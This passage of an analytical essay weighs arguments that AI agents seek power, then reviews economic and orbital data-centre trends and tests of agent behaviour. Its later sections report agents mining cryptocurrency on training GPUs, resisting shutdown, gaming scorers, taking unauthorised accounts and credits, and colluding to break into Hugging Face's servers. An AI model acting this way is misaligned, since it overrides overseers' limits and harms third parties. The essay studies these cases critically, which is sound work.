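He also argues that designers could exploit the theorem by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most ways of shuffling the agent's goals favour going in. A defender could reply that a clever agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally because they are so similar. But then we can no longer infer much about what the agent will choose from the number of states, and the argument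 that agents avoid shutdown also relies on counting states.

Thorstad also points out that shuffling an agent's values doesn't show what that agent would do. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a possible robber, but doesn't show that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more shuffled versions of his values that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, the chance that an AI system ends up with an open-ended goal depends on how its developers train it, and the model doesn't include training.

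### Why imperfect goals aren't enough

Another argument is that it is difficult to give an AI system the intended goal, and that if developers deploy many misaligned systems (ones with goals people would not want them to have), some might seek enormous power. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but it would hardly take over the world to get them to drink more.

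He suggests two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough. A system might see far too little wrong with disempowering people, or it might value something else so highly that the amount it could achieve would outweigh the harm. The projection also requires a goal that the system can always advance by gathering more resources, and a system could have such a goal without either kind of misalignment.

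The known failures are much smaller. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a system for the height of a red Lego brick's top, intending it to stack the brick on a blue one. It learned to turn the red brick on end. In another, a system that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests when keys were plentiful. The second case is closer to the projection because the system sought more of a resource than it could use. Thorstad notes that many of these examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the failure that a catastrophe would require.

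Thorstad expects more capable systems to understand instructions better. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model could recognise the problem, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system would act over a long task. The argument from misalignment shows that some systems may have goals their designers didn't intend, but it doesn't establish how many of those goals would be open-ended.

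### Power without knowing the goal

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. Like Gallow, he imagines an agent whose goals we know nothing about, but he doesn't require the values it assigns to different outcomes to be independent. He assumes only that we have no reason to expect it to prefer one outcome to another, that any set of preferences is possible, and that it isn't indifferent to everything.

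Tarsney describes an agent's position by the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, the agent is more likely to choose the position with more lotteries. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to prefer it and will accept a small risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that more money, energy or compute might extend an agent's options in this way, though he admits that the comparison is quite idealised.

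In practice, most choices close off some possibilities while opening others. It may then be impossible to say which position gives more power without knowing the agent's goal. Tarsney proves this with a choice between two abilities. With ten possible outcomes, an agent could rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely, or it could make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. Suppose the agent values a good outcome at 1 and a bad one at 0:

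| Agent's view of the ten outcomes | Expected value if it rules one out | Expected value if it makes one more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nine good, one bad | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One good, nine bad | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Because the easy-to-please agent gets more from the veto and the hard-to-please agent gets more from the boost, no single ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of both.

This problem mostly disappears for an agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that such near-absolute power would attract most agents, unless the alternative is already very good or they would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt. His result is therefore most predictive for what Bostrom calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals. It may predict relatively little in a world where even the strongest agents face opposition.

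An agent can have power over outcomes without a star's worth of energy. If its goal needs only one planet's resources, it could have near-absolute power over everything it cares about without capturing the rest of the Sun's light.

Tarsney also remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. That is right when deciding how careful to be, but a 50% chance is much weaker support for a forecast, especially one that needs four other claims to be true.

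### Goals that can be met

An agent can fully meet a satiable goal, such as keeping a town's water clean, with limited resources. Agents can also stop short of the best result even when their goals have no natural end. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes "satisficing" agents, which search until they find an action above a set standard and then stop. The idea comes from bounded rationality, a theory associated with Herbert Simon. A satisficing agent doesn't need to find the best plan, but it could still choose an enormous one, because building a Dyson swarm might be the first plan it finds that meets the standard.

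The usual reply is that an agent with a satiable goal would still want resources to make success more certain, or to protect what it has achieved. Bostrom's machine that keeps checking its 32 paperclips is an example. Tarsney's easy-to-please agent has a similar motive, since it particularly wants to guard against the few outcomes it considers bad.

Such a motive is weak when the agent is already likely to succeed. Suppose extra resources would raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. If trying to get them carried more than about a 0.09% risk of ruining everything, perhaps because people would switch the system off, the attempt would lower its overall chance of success. The reply therefore works only if gathering the resources takes almost no effort and carries very little risk.

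Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that whether a powerful system fights or cooperates depends on how much it expects from cooperation compared with winning or losing a conflict. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing 0. A system with modest needs that expects 0.99 from cooperation gains by fighting only if its chance of winning is above 99%, while a system that wants everything and expects only 0.01 from cooperation gains if its chance is above 1%. Shulman suggests building systems whose demands people could satisfy with few resources, and credibly committing to make cooperation more worthwhile for systems that might be a threat.

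### Goals with a deadline

Spending too long on preparation can defeat some goals. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Designing better computers first would only delay the delivery.

A distant deadline limits acquisition less than a near one. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible by the end of the century has time to build factories that build more factories, and it has reason to keep doing so until just before the deadline.

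Discounting has a similar weakness. An agent that values each year 10% less than the year before gives a result a century away about one 38,000th of the weight of the same result today. It could still start a project lasting centuries if its resources doubled every year, because waiting a year would turn one unit into two, which are worth 1.8 units today. The agent would keep reinvesting for as long as that growth continued. At 1% growth, waiting would turn one unit into 1.01, worth about 0.91 today, so it would use the resources at once. Heavy discounting therefore limits acquisition only when growth is slower than the discount, or when returns take a long time to arrive.

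The argument for reinvesting assumes that nobody blocks the growth or takes the proceeds, and that twice the resources are worth twice as much to the agent, which isn't true if its goal is satiable. Bostrom separately replies that a discount also shrinks the present value of the resources needed to launch a probe. This assumes that the agent has no good use for those resources sooner. If the probe's fuel could serve the agent's goal today, launching the probe means giving up the fuel's full, undiscounted value.

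### Goals that count resource use as a cost

Designers could also make an agent's goal include a penalty for the resources it uses. A constant penalty per unit stops Minsky's machine, because each further check on its proof is worth less than the last. But it doesn't limit an agent whose benefits don't diminish. If each unit of energy produces 5 units of value and the penalty is 3, the agent gains 2 from every unit, including the trillionth. If the penalty is 6, the agent uses no energy. For the agent to use a moderate amount, the penalty has to rise with use. If it starts at 3 and increases by 0.001 with each unit, the agent stops after about 2,000 units.

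*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes agents as pursuing goals with limited information, time and resources, and includes resource budgets and decisions about when to stop. A fixed budget limits how much an agent can use, but the agent might still try to persuade someone to increase it. An agent whose goal penalizes resource use has less reason to want an increase.

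The main reply is that a charge for resource use might not measure everything the system uses. A system that pays for its own electricity might get another company's computers to do the work, if the charge doesn't cover them. This is worthwhile only if the other company's help is cheap and nobody notices, so the reply again assumes low costs and little opposition. Designers could try to charge for everything the system causes others to use, but they would need a way to measure it.

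### Goals that forbid certain means

An agent may want something badly and still refuse to get it in certain ways, as in Thorstad's bank example. In his 2024 paper, he suggests that designers could have a system estimate the probability, γ, that people would judge an act not to be morally catastrophic. The system could then multiply the act's value by γ or γ², or refuse any act whose γ falls below some threshold.

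The three versions differ in how well they restrain an agent when the stakes are large. Suppose a harmless plan is worth 50 with a γ of 1, and seizing the world's power stations is worth 1,000 with a γ of 0.1. Multiplying by γ leaves the seizure worth 100, so the agent still prefers it. Multiplying by γ² reduces it to 10, so the agent chooses the harmless plan. But if the seizure were worth a million, multiplying by γ² would still leave it worth 10,000. An agent with an open-ended goal may see stakes at least that large, so only the threshold reliably stops it. Even then, the threshold depends on the agent's own estimate, and the agent might raise γ by persuading people to accept the act.

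Tarsney considers agents that dislike power-seeking itself. He agrees that a strong enough dislike could outweigh any benefit, so we could never be certain that an agent would seek power. But if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is as likely to like power for its own sake as to dislike it. The usefulness of power could then still make the agent more likely to seek it than avoid it. Thorstad would reply that we do know something about the agent's preferences, because designers choose and test the systems they build.

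A ban on some ways of acquiring resources also leaves others open. An agent that won't steal can buy land and power stations, and an agent that won't harm anyone can mine an uninhabited asteroid. An agent that keeps to its rules would have to stop if people refused to sell or objected to the mining. To limit acquisition even when nobody objects, designers would need a rule about quantity, such as a cap on the energy a system uses. The cap would also have to apply to any successors, or the system could build one without a cap.

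## The case that competition and growth would raise energy use whoever is in charge

Even if designers build AI systems that never seek more computing power than they need, energy use could still climb towards the scale of a star, because the people and organisations that own the systems may want more. A company may want more computing power to sell, a government may want to stay ahead of a rival, and an investor may want a return. Limiting what a system takes on its own initiative would do little to limit energy use if its owner kept ordering more.

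### Growth that nobody plans

In a 1960 report, Dyson calculated that population and industry would grow by a factor of a trillion in about 3,000 years if they grew by 1% a year. He expected "Malthusian pressures", the tendency of a population to grow until it strains its resources, to push an intelligent species to use most of its star's light within a few thousand years of industrialising. His argument doesn't require anyone to want a Dyson sphere, only that each generation want slightly more than the one before.

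The part about population now looks weak. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at a little over ten billion later this century. Energy use per person has also stopped rising in some rich countries. The United States uses about as much energy as it did in 2000, although its economy has grown by more than half. If ten billion people each used as much as an American does now, about 9,400 watts, the total would be 9.4 × 10¹³ watts, which is less than five times present use. That is just over two of the 44 doublings needed to match the Sun. The other doublings would need demand that keeps growing after people are comfortable.

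### When computers can do all the work

Demand for labour might be of that kind if computers could do the work. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which enough compute can perform any economically valuable task. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential to growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. Presumably, generating electricity is bottleneck work and live theatre is supplementary. In the model, the economy automates all the bottleneck work as compute expands, though people may keep some of the supplementary work.

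From then on, output depends on compute in a very simple way. Roughly,

output = A × (C + H)

where C is the compute in use, H is the compute it would take to reproduce the work people still do, and A is the output from each unit. Suppose C is 99 and H is 1. Doubling the compute raises output from 100A to 199A, so it almost doubles the economy. Doubling the number of computers today would do much less, because people would still have to do most of the other work.

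Wages in the model approach the cost of the compute that could replace the worker. If computers costing $5,000 a year could do someone's job, employers would have little reason to pay more than that. Labour's share of total income falls towards zero because the supply of compute keeps growing and the supply of human labour doesn't.

In Restrepo's economy, the millionth unit of compute adds as much output as the thousandth, whereas Minsky's machine gained less and less from rechecking its proof. Investors therefore have reason to keep buying compute as long as a unit costs less than it earns. More efficient chips wouldn't necessarily reduce the demand for energy. If a watt supported ten times as much computing, it would earn ten times as much, and investors would have more reason to build power stations.

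But the cost of a unit of compute may rise as companies use up the best sites and the cheapest materials. The basic model also takes the growth of compute as given. It shows why owners would value more compute, but not whether they could keep producing it.

### Why restraint is hard to keep

Even if most owners decide that they have enough, a minority who don't can come to dominate. Suppose there are 100 firms of equal size, and 99 of them pay out all their profits and stay the same size. The other reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year. After 49 years it is larger than the other 99 combined, although no owner has changed their mind. Gallow's doubts about what an agent with random desires would want don't affect this argument, because it requires only one firm that keeps expanding.

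It does need the other 99 to stand by and watch. Firms in one country live under a government that can tax or break up the one that grows. Rival states have no government above them, and their position is often closer to this one, where the numbers show how well state A does:

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival expands |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3 | 0 |
| A expands | 4 | 2 |

A does better by expanding, whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both expand and each gets 2, though both would have preferred 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

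States sometimes resolve such dilemmas. A protocol to the Antarctic Treaty has banned mining in Antarctica since 1998, and inspections and penalties can deter cheating on other agreements. In the table, a state that breaks a mutual limit gains 1. If the penalty is 3 and the chance of detection is 50%, the expected penalty is 1.5, so the state does better to comply. Very large energy use is also hard to hide, because power stations, launch sites and satellites are visible from a distance.

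People who expect expansion can answer that the ban on Antarctic mining has been easy to keep because nobody has had much to gain from breaking it. A limit on energy would also have to last indefinitely, and a state that broke it might grow too strong to punish. But a cheating state would have to double its energy use many times before it outgrew everyone else, and its rivals would see it happening. The dilemma makes a one-off promise unreliable, but it doesn't show that inspection and enforcement must fail. It also disappears if extra compute isn't worth much, because a state would then gain little by expanding alone.

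### The application for a million satellites

Companies are already proposing to move computing off the planet for commercial reasons. On 30 January 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to let it operate up to one million satellites as solar-powered data centres. In a notice inviting comments, the FCC (2026) quoted SpaceX's description of the system as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a reply to its opponents, gave a commercial reason, surging demand for AI computing.

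SpaceX has competitors in building data centers in space. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a cost analysis by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, lists projects by Google, Blue Origin and several start-ups. A Chinese constellation of 12 satellites has already run one of Alibaba's AI models. Forethought also sees a reason for SpaceX to build early, even at a loss, because it may be the only company with cheap heavy-lift launches for several years and could secure the market before others catch up.

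The FCC approved the constellation, now called Starmind, on 25 November 2026. National rivalry was part of the official case for it. Mathur's *Data centres in space?* quotes the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, calling data centres "essential to sustaining America's leadership in SI" (superintelligence). Musk called the project "a great asset to America and the world" (*SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

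IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026) reports that the order, DA 26-1273, sets four deadlines. The last column below gives the pace SpaceX would need if it did only the minimum by each date.

| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Average added per day since the last deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | – |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 137 |
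| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 365 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 |

SpaceX launched about 2,500 of its Starlink communications satellites in 2025. At that rate, launching a million satellites would take 400 years, which fits Amazon's complaint, reported by Mathur, that deployment could take centuries. SpaceX could start well before 2033 and spread the work out, but if the satellites last five years, as Starlink's do, it would also have to replace 200,000 a year to keep a million running.

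Missing a deadline would invalidate the authorisation. Regulators commonly set such deadlines to stop companies from reserving orbits and frequencies they don't use. The deadlines also give SpaceX a reason to keep building when it might otherwise settle for a smaller fleet.

The FCC granted only part of SpaceX's application and deferred the rest, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). The order covers orbits between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up and allows radio links only as a backup to the lasers that will normally connect the satellites. The 15-year licence starts when SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is working.

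The FCC has accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for satellites below 600 kilometres. SpaceX intends to put 998,240 satellites above 686 kilometres, according to the Russian article *Орбита не резиновая* (2026), which would leave fewer than 2,000 of the planned million for lower orbits. IBTimes UK reports that SpaceX must file a final debris plan before deploying anything above 600 kilometres, but according to *Орбита не резиновая*, it must do so only for satellites that it doesn't intend to burn up in the atmosphere, such as those it wants to send into orbit around the Sun.

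The FCC asked for no financial bond or environmental review, as the satellite analyst Glenn Canales points out in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit* (2026). It also rejected petitions from Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. A government that sees computing as a contest with other countries has less reason to slow it down, even where it has the legal power to.

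### Whether orbit would be cheaper

Musk has said that "the lowest-cost place to put AI will be space" within two or three years. Forethought finds the idea credible but expects it to take longer. A solar panel in an orbit that follows the boundary between day and night is almost always in sunlight, so it needs little battery storage and produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. The obstacle is the launch price, which is about $1,500 per kilogram. Forethought estimates that solar power in space would cost the same as off-grid solar power on Earth if the launch price fell to about $250 per kilogram, and that a complete orbital data centre would cost the same as one on the ground at about $100 per kilogram.

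These are its estimates for one gigawatt of computing over five years, in billions of dollars:

| | Computing hardware | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | 25.6 | 12.0 | 37.6 |
| Ground, own solar and gas | 25.6 | 11.2 | 36.8 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | 25.6 | 22.6 | 48.2 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | 25.6 | 9.4 | 35.0 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | 25.6 | 4.7 | 30.3 |

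Computing in orbit would cost about 5% less than the cheapest option on the ground at a launch price of $100 per kilogram, and 18% less at $50. The saving is small because computing hardware makes up about 70% of the ground cost, so even free electricity and buildings couldn't reduce the total by more than about 30%. If the hardware became ten times cheaper and nothing else changed, computing in orbit at the $50 launch price would cost about half as much as on the ground. Cheap sunlight is therefore a modest reason to leave Earth today, and could become a strong one if automated factories made chips cheap.

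The launch price depends on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. Forethought assumes that a complete rocket costs $90 million to build and carries 150 tonnes when SpaceX recovers both stages. If each stage flew ten times, a flight would cost $9 million for the rocket and $5 million for operations, or $93 per kilogram. SpaceX's smaller Falcon boosters typically fly about 15 times. But Falcon's upper stage doesn't return, and Starship's upper stage has to survive re-entry at more than 1,400°C. The Los Angeles Times reported that by the time of the licence, the launch tower's arms had caught a returning Starship, though its booster had exploded the day before.

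Cooling is the best-known engineering objection. Space has no air to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so slightly warmer radiators can be much smaller. In Forethought's model, a square metre of panel radiating from both sides sheds 633 watts at 20°C and 866 watts at 40°C, after subtracting the heat it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. Cooling then makes up 2% to 5% of the total cost. But the model assumes light radiators that nobody has flown at the necessary scale. With radiators as heavy as those on the International Space Station, launch at $100 per kilogram would cost an extra $3.5 billion per gigawatt, and building on the ground would again be cheaper than building in orbit.

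Broken chips are a more expensive problem, because no technician can replace them. Forethought assumes that about 9% fail each year, the rate in a large cluster that Meta ran on the ground. At that rate, 62% of the chips (0.91⁵) would still work after five years, and the panels and radiators built for the rest would be partly wasted. The cost estimates allow for this, but nobody knows the true failure rate in orbit. Links between satellites are also far slower than cables inside a building, so early orbital data centres would be better suited to answering users' questions than to training the largest models, which requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly.

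Forethought concludes that orbit is unlikely to hold a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030 but could hold much or even most of the capacity added during the 2030s. This assumes that AI doesn't transform the economy first. The pace is still very uncertain. Forethought's slow scenario has about 4 gigawatts in orbit in 2031, and its fast one has up to 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

Canales, who used to work for Viasat, is more sceptical and expects a pilot fleet at most. He reviewed four independent cost models, in which orbital computing costs between one and a half and more than three times as much as the same capacity on the ground. He also points out that regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, while SpaceX says its goal of adding 100 gigawatts a year would take thousands. Amazon, a competitor in satellite internet, dismissed SpaceX's plans as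 a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan".

Forethought estimates that 145 launches a year could carry about half a gigawatt of computing. If satellites last five years, a fleet launched at that rate would never grow much beyond 2.5 gigawatts. US regulators could therefore keep orbital computing small by leaving the launch limit unchanged. Forethought thinks they probably won't, because recent executive orders direct agencies to speed up launch approvals, but it notes that a later administration might be stricter.

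Other objections concern harms that wouldn't fall on SpaceX alone. The US Government Accountability Office has warned that crowded orbits could endanger crewed missions. The astrophysicist Adam Becker fears chains of collisions and a more polluted night sky, according to TechRadar's *'This will be a great asset to America and the world'*. Forethought adds that satellites burning up on re-entry leave aluminium oxide in the upper atmosphere. A 100-gigawatt fleet could leave 30 to 70 times as much as the constellations companies now plan, which might affect the ozone layer. These harms could eventually turn governments against the expansion.

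Moving data centres to orbit also changes who can object. A company building on the ground may wait five years for a grid connection, and by one count, local opposition had blocked or delayed more than $98 billion of US data-centre projects by mid-2025. A satellite operator deals mainly with two federal agencies. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* compares the plan to moving a factory out of town to avoid the zoning rules. Local limits may therefore move growth without stopping it. National limits are harder to escape while so few companies can launch at this scale.

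### How large a step it would be

Each satellite's solar array would generate up to 250 kilowatts, according to New Atlas, but steady use would probably be lower. The satellite would have about 110 square metres of double-sided radiator, turned edge-on to the Sun. Forethought's formula implies that a radiator of that size would shed about 175 kilowatts of heat at 80°C, which is close to the temperature at which modern chips slow down to avoid damage.

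A million satellites using 175 kilowatts each would need 175 gigawatts. That is about three times the average power used by the world's data centres in 2025, and a little under 1% of all human energy use. It is about 5 parts in 10¹⁶ of the Sun's output, or less than 7 parts in 10¹⁶ at the full 250 kilowatts per satellite.

On Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale, Starmind would raise humanity's rating from 0.7301 to 0.7305. A fleet that size would have to double about 51 times to use as much power as the Sun gives off. If it doubled every five years, as each generation of satellites wore out, that would take about 255 years. Nearly all the later satellites would have to orbit the Sun instead of the Earth.

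## Whether present AI systems seek computing power

People order the data centres and satellites. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers tested whether AI systems also try to get computing power for themselves. They tested agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them run programs and work through long tasks. Over the same period, agents in two real incidents used computers in ways that nobody had authorised.

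### What would count as evidence

The clearest evidence would be an agent that, unprompted, acquires more compute than it needs across different tasks and goals. Suppose an agent asked to sort a customer list, which one computer can do in a minute, rents fifty. If it also rents more computers than it needs to translate a novel or plan a delivery route, the tasks can't explain its behaviour, and a general tendency to gather compute becomes a plausible explanation.

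Other behaviour can look like seeking computing power. An agent may use a lot of compute because its task requires it, as training a large model does. An agent that breaks rules to get a better score on a test is pursuing the score, and takes computers only if they help with that. If a prompt tells an agent to pursue its goal no matter what, the agent may just be following instructions when it acquires more compute.

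An agent that rents a server when asked has shown that it can acquire computing power, but not that it would do so unasked.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

One of the two incidents seems at first to fit this description. It comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on ROME, an open-source agent built mainly for programming. Alibaba Cloud's firewall warned the development team about suspicious traffic from its training servers. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a configuration mistake, but the warnings recurred over several training runs, at times when the agent was using its tools and running code.

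The team found that the agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and had used the graphics processors (GPUs) supplied for its training to mine cryptocurrency. According to the report, the agent had not been prompted to do either, and its tasks didn't require it. The report calls both "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning.

By the team's account, the behaviour was unprompted and went beyond the task. But the mining used up computing power on GPUs the agent already had. The money from mining could in principle buy more computing power, but the team doesn't report that the agent tried to buy anything or had a plan for the proceeds. "Instrumental" implies that the mining served some further goal, and the team doesn't identify one.

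Mining programs are common on the internet, so the agent may instead have learned to produce them from its training data and run one while trying out commands. The ROME report doesn't include the number of mining episodes or the agent's reasoning before them, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The case shows that an agent in training can misuse expensive hardware without being asked, but it is weak evidence that the agent wanted more compute.

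### Tests in ordinary computer work

In a controlled test, researchers can decide beforehand what each task needs. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven leading models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave them routine maintenance jobs. It counted the use of anything beyond the minimum resources and permissions for a job as possible power-seeking. For example, this would include a model giving itself unrestricted control of the machine when its job was only to create an account that can read log files and do nothing else.

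The models did 2,800 tasks. Some conditions included a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests. Other language models judged the results, and Azarm and colleagues used human ratings to correct for the judges' errors. The corrected rate of power-seeking was between 0 and about 5%, depending on the model. When prompts explicitly told the models to seek power, the judges detected it every time, so the low rates probably don't mean that the test couldn't detect power-seeking.

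Those rates cover five kinds of behaviour, including resisting shutdown and hiding actions, so they don't show that any model gathered resources 5% of the time. Azarm and colleagues conclude that spontaneous power-seeking was minimal in this setting. They more often found models gaming the tests that checked their work and resisting changes to their goals.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closer to testing whether AI systems seek compute. In one of its seven tasks, an agent must submit a job to a GPU cluster before a deadline. It can request a larger quota or break the rules by using an account with more privileges. In another, a cloud service is running out of money, and the agent can take credits from another team without approval. The other tasks include avoiding a scheduled shutdown and passing an audit.

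Each task had eight versions, which differed in such things as whether anyone was watching and whether the official route worked. Ten models tried every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut, or did something similar, in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. They did this in roughly 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models.

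Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the ordinary version, or about 33 extra cases in 210 runs. Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. The agents were therefore more likely to break a rule when they couldn't finish otherwise, as one would expect if they were reasoning about means and ends. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that this doesn't necessarily reflect strategic planning against human interests.

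Even the GPU task doesn't test whether an agent wants surplus compute, because an agent that borrows a better account to run one job is getting what the job needs. To show that it wants more, it would have to keep the account for later or submit jobs nobody had asked for.

### Why the results depend on the test

Some earlier experiments found far more dramatic behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI "scheming", describes one in which models solving maths problems were instructed to shut themselves down. They sometimes prevented the shutdown, even when explicitly told to allow it. In another, models playing chess against a much stronger program occasionally altered the board. The review notes that researchers often use such behaviour as a stand-in for power-seeking. Neither experiment involved an agent collecting resources.

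The wording of the instructions strongly affects how models behave. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, a later analysis attributed much of the resistance to shutdown to ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to the prompt. They also cite a study by Hopman and colleagues, in which agents rarely schemed when given realistic opportunities to protect themselves or acquire resources, but the rate was very sensitive to lines in the prompt that encouraged more agency. Models may also role-play. If a model acts the part of a rebellious computer in an obviously fictional story, that tells us little about how it would manage a real computer.

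Training changes the results too. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested successive versions of OLMo-3, an open language model, as it went through reinforcement learning. If rewarding success steadily taught models to seek power, the rate of instrumental behaviour should have kept rising:

| Stage of training | Rate of instrumental behaviour |
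|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 25.0% |
| Near step 200 | 46.1% |
| End | 11.8% |

The rate nearly doubled and then fell to less than half its starting level. In preliminary results for a larger version, with 32 billion parameters, it also fell, from 35.5% at the start to 22.4% at the end. These figures are hard to compare with the 5% in *Instrumental Choices*, because the studies define and provoke the behaviour differently. But the pattern is relevant to ROME, whose developers blamed reinforcement learning, because it shows that the apparent effect of such training can depend on when the model is tested. A test early in OLMo-3's reinforcement learning would have suggested that the training made the problem worse, although by the end it had reduced the rate.

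*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) instead let agents run continuously with a memory and no task. It found three patterns that recurred across models, which its title calls "meta-cognitive", or about thinking itself. The paper suggests that the patterns probably come from the models' training data and design. This kind of test could reveal a basic urge to acquire computing power, if there were one. It can't test instrumental convergence, because an agent with nothing to achieve has no use for more computing power.

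### Whether agents could get compute if they tried

Researchers study AI systems' ability to get more compute as part of self-replication, in which a system copies itself onto other computers and keeps the copies running. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that divides the process into four parts: obtaining resources, copying out the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), setting up the copy on new hardware, and keeping it running there.

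Getting hold of computers is among the easier of the four parts. AISI reported that the five best models did consistently well at obtaining compute, for instance by finding their way around a cloud provider's website. They had more trouble setting up copies on the new machines and keeping them there. Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time but were improving quickly.

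These tests measure skill, and researchers tell the model what to do. Many use simulated payment processors and cloud services, which may be easier to deal with than real ones. AISI cautions that passing every part wouldn't prove that a model could carry out the whole process.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites AISI results showing that AI systems' scores on self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts to self-replicate in its evaluations over that period. Agents in other controlled tests have tried to copy themselves, but usually after something specific in the situation triggered it.

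Researchers still disagree about how close AI agents are to replicating themselves in practice. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares RepliBench with a study by Pan and colleagues that reached a more alarming conclusion. It rates the overall evidence as "speculative" because neither study shows an agent replicating for long without help while also having to find resources and avoid detection.

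### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and on about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning.

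The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that requires them to break into a program through one specified weakness. This is impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the scorer, the software that decides whether they pass. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another shared an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

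An AI system working for the investigators examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several motives:

| Motive | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
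| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60 of the 100 was to understand or reach the scorer, and for roughly 30 more it was to find solutions or other agents' records.

This is good evidence of instrumental reasoning. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and many recognised that it was outside their task. They did it because they thought something there might help them pass. Agents with different programs to break into also sought the same information and access, much as Omohundro and Bostrom would predict. But they were all trying to pass the same kind of test, so this shows convergence among agents with similar goals, while the theory predicts it even among agents with very different goals.

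It is much weaker evidence of a drive for compute. The agents gained use of an outside company's rented cloud machine, but METR describes them using it to reach the internet and as a base for the attack. "Shared infrastructure" could include processors, but METR's list has no separate entry for computing power. More computing power wouldn't have helped much anyway, because the task was impossible. An agent choosing sensible means would have looked for information about the scorer, as most of them did.

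The agents also didn't consistently protect themselves, although self-preservation is on Bostrom's list. Some risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to gather information for the others. Several had already concluded they were unlikely to pass. One OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to cooperate in some situations, which could explain part of this behaviour, but METR didn't investigate how it arose in training.

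The figures for motives are also provisional. The investigators relied heavily on AI systems to read the records, found that those systems made mistakes, and had no time to check the classification of motives carefully.

### What this can tell us about more capable systems

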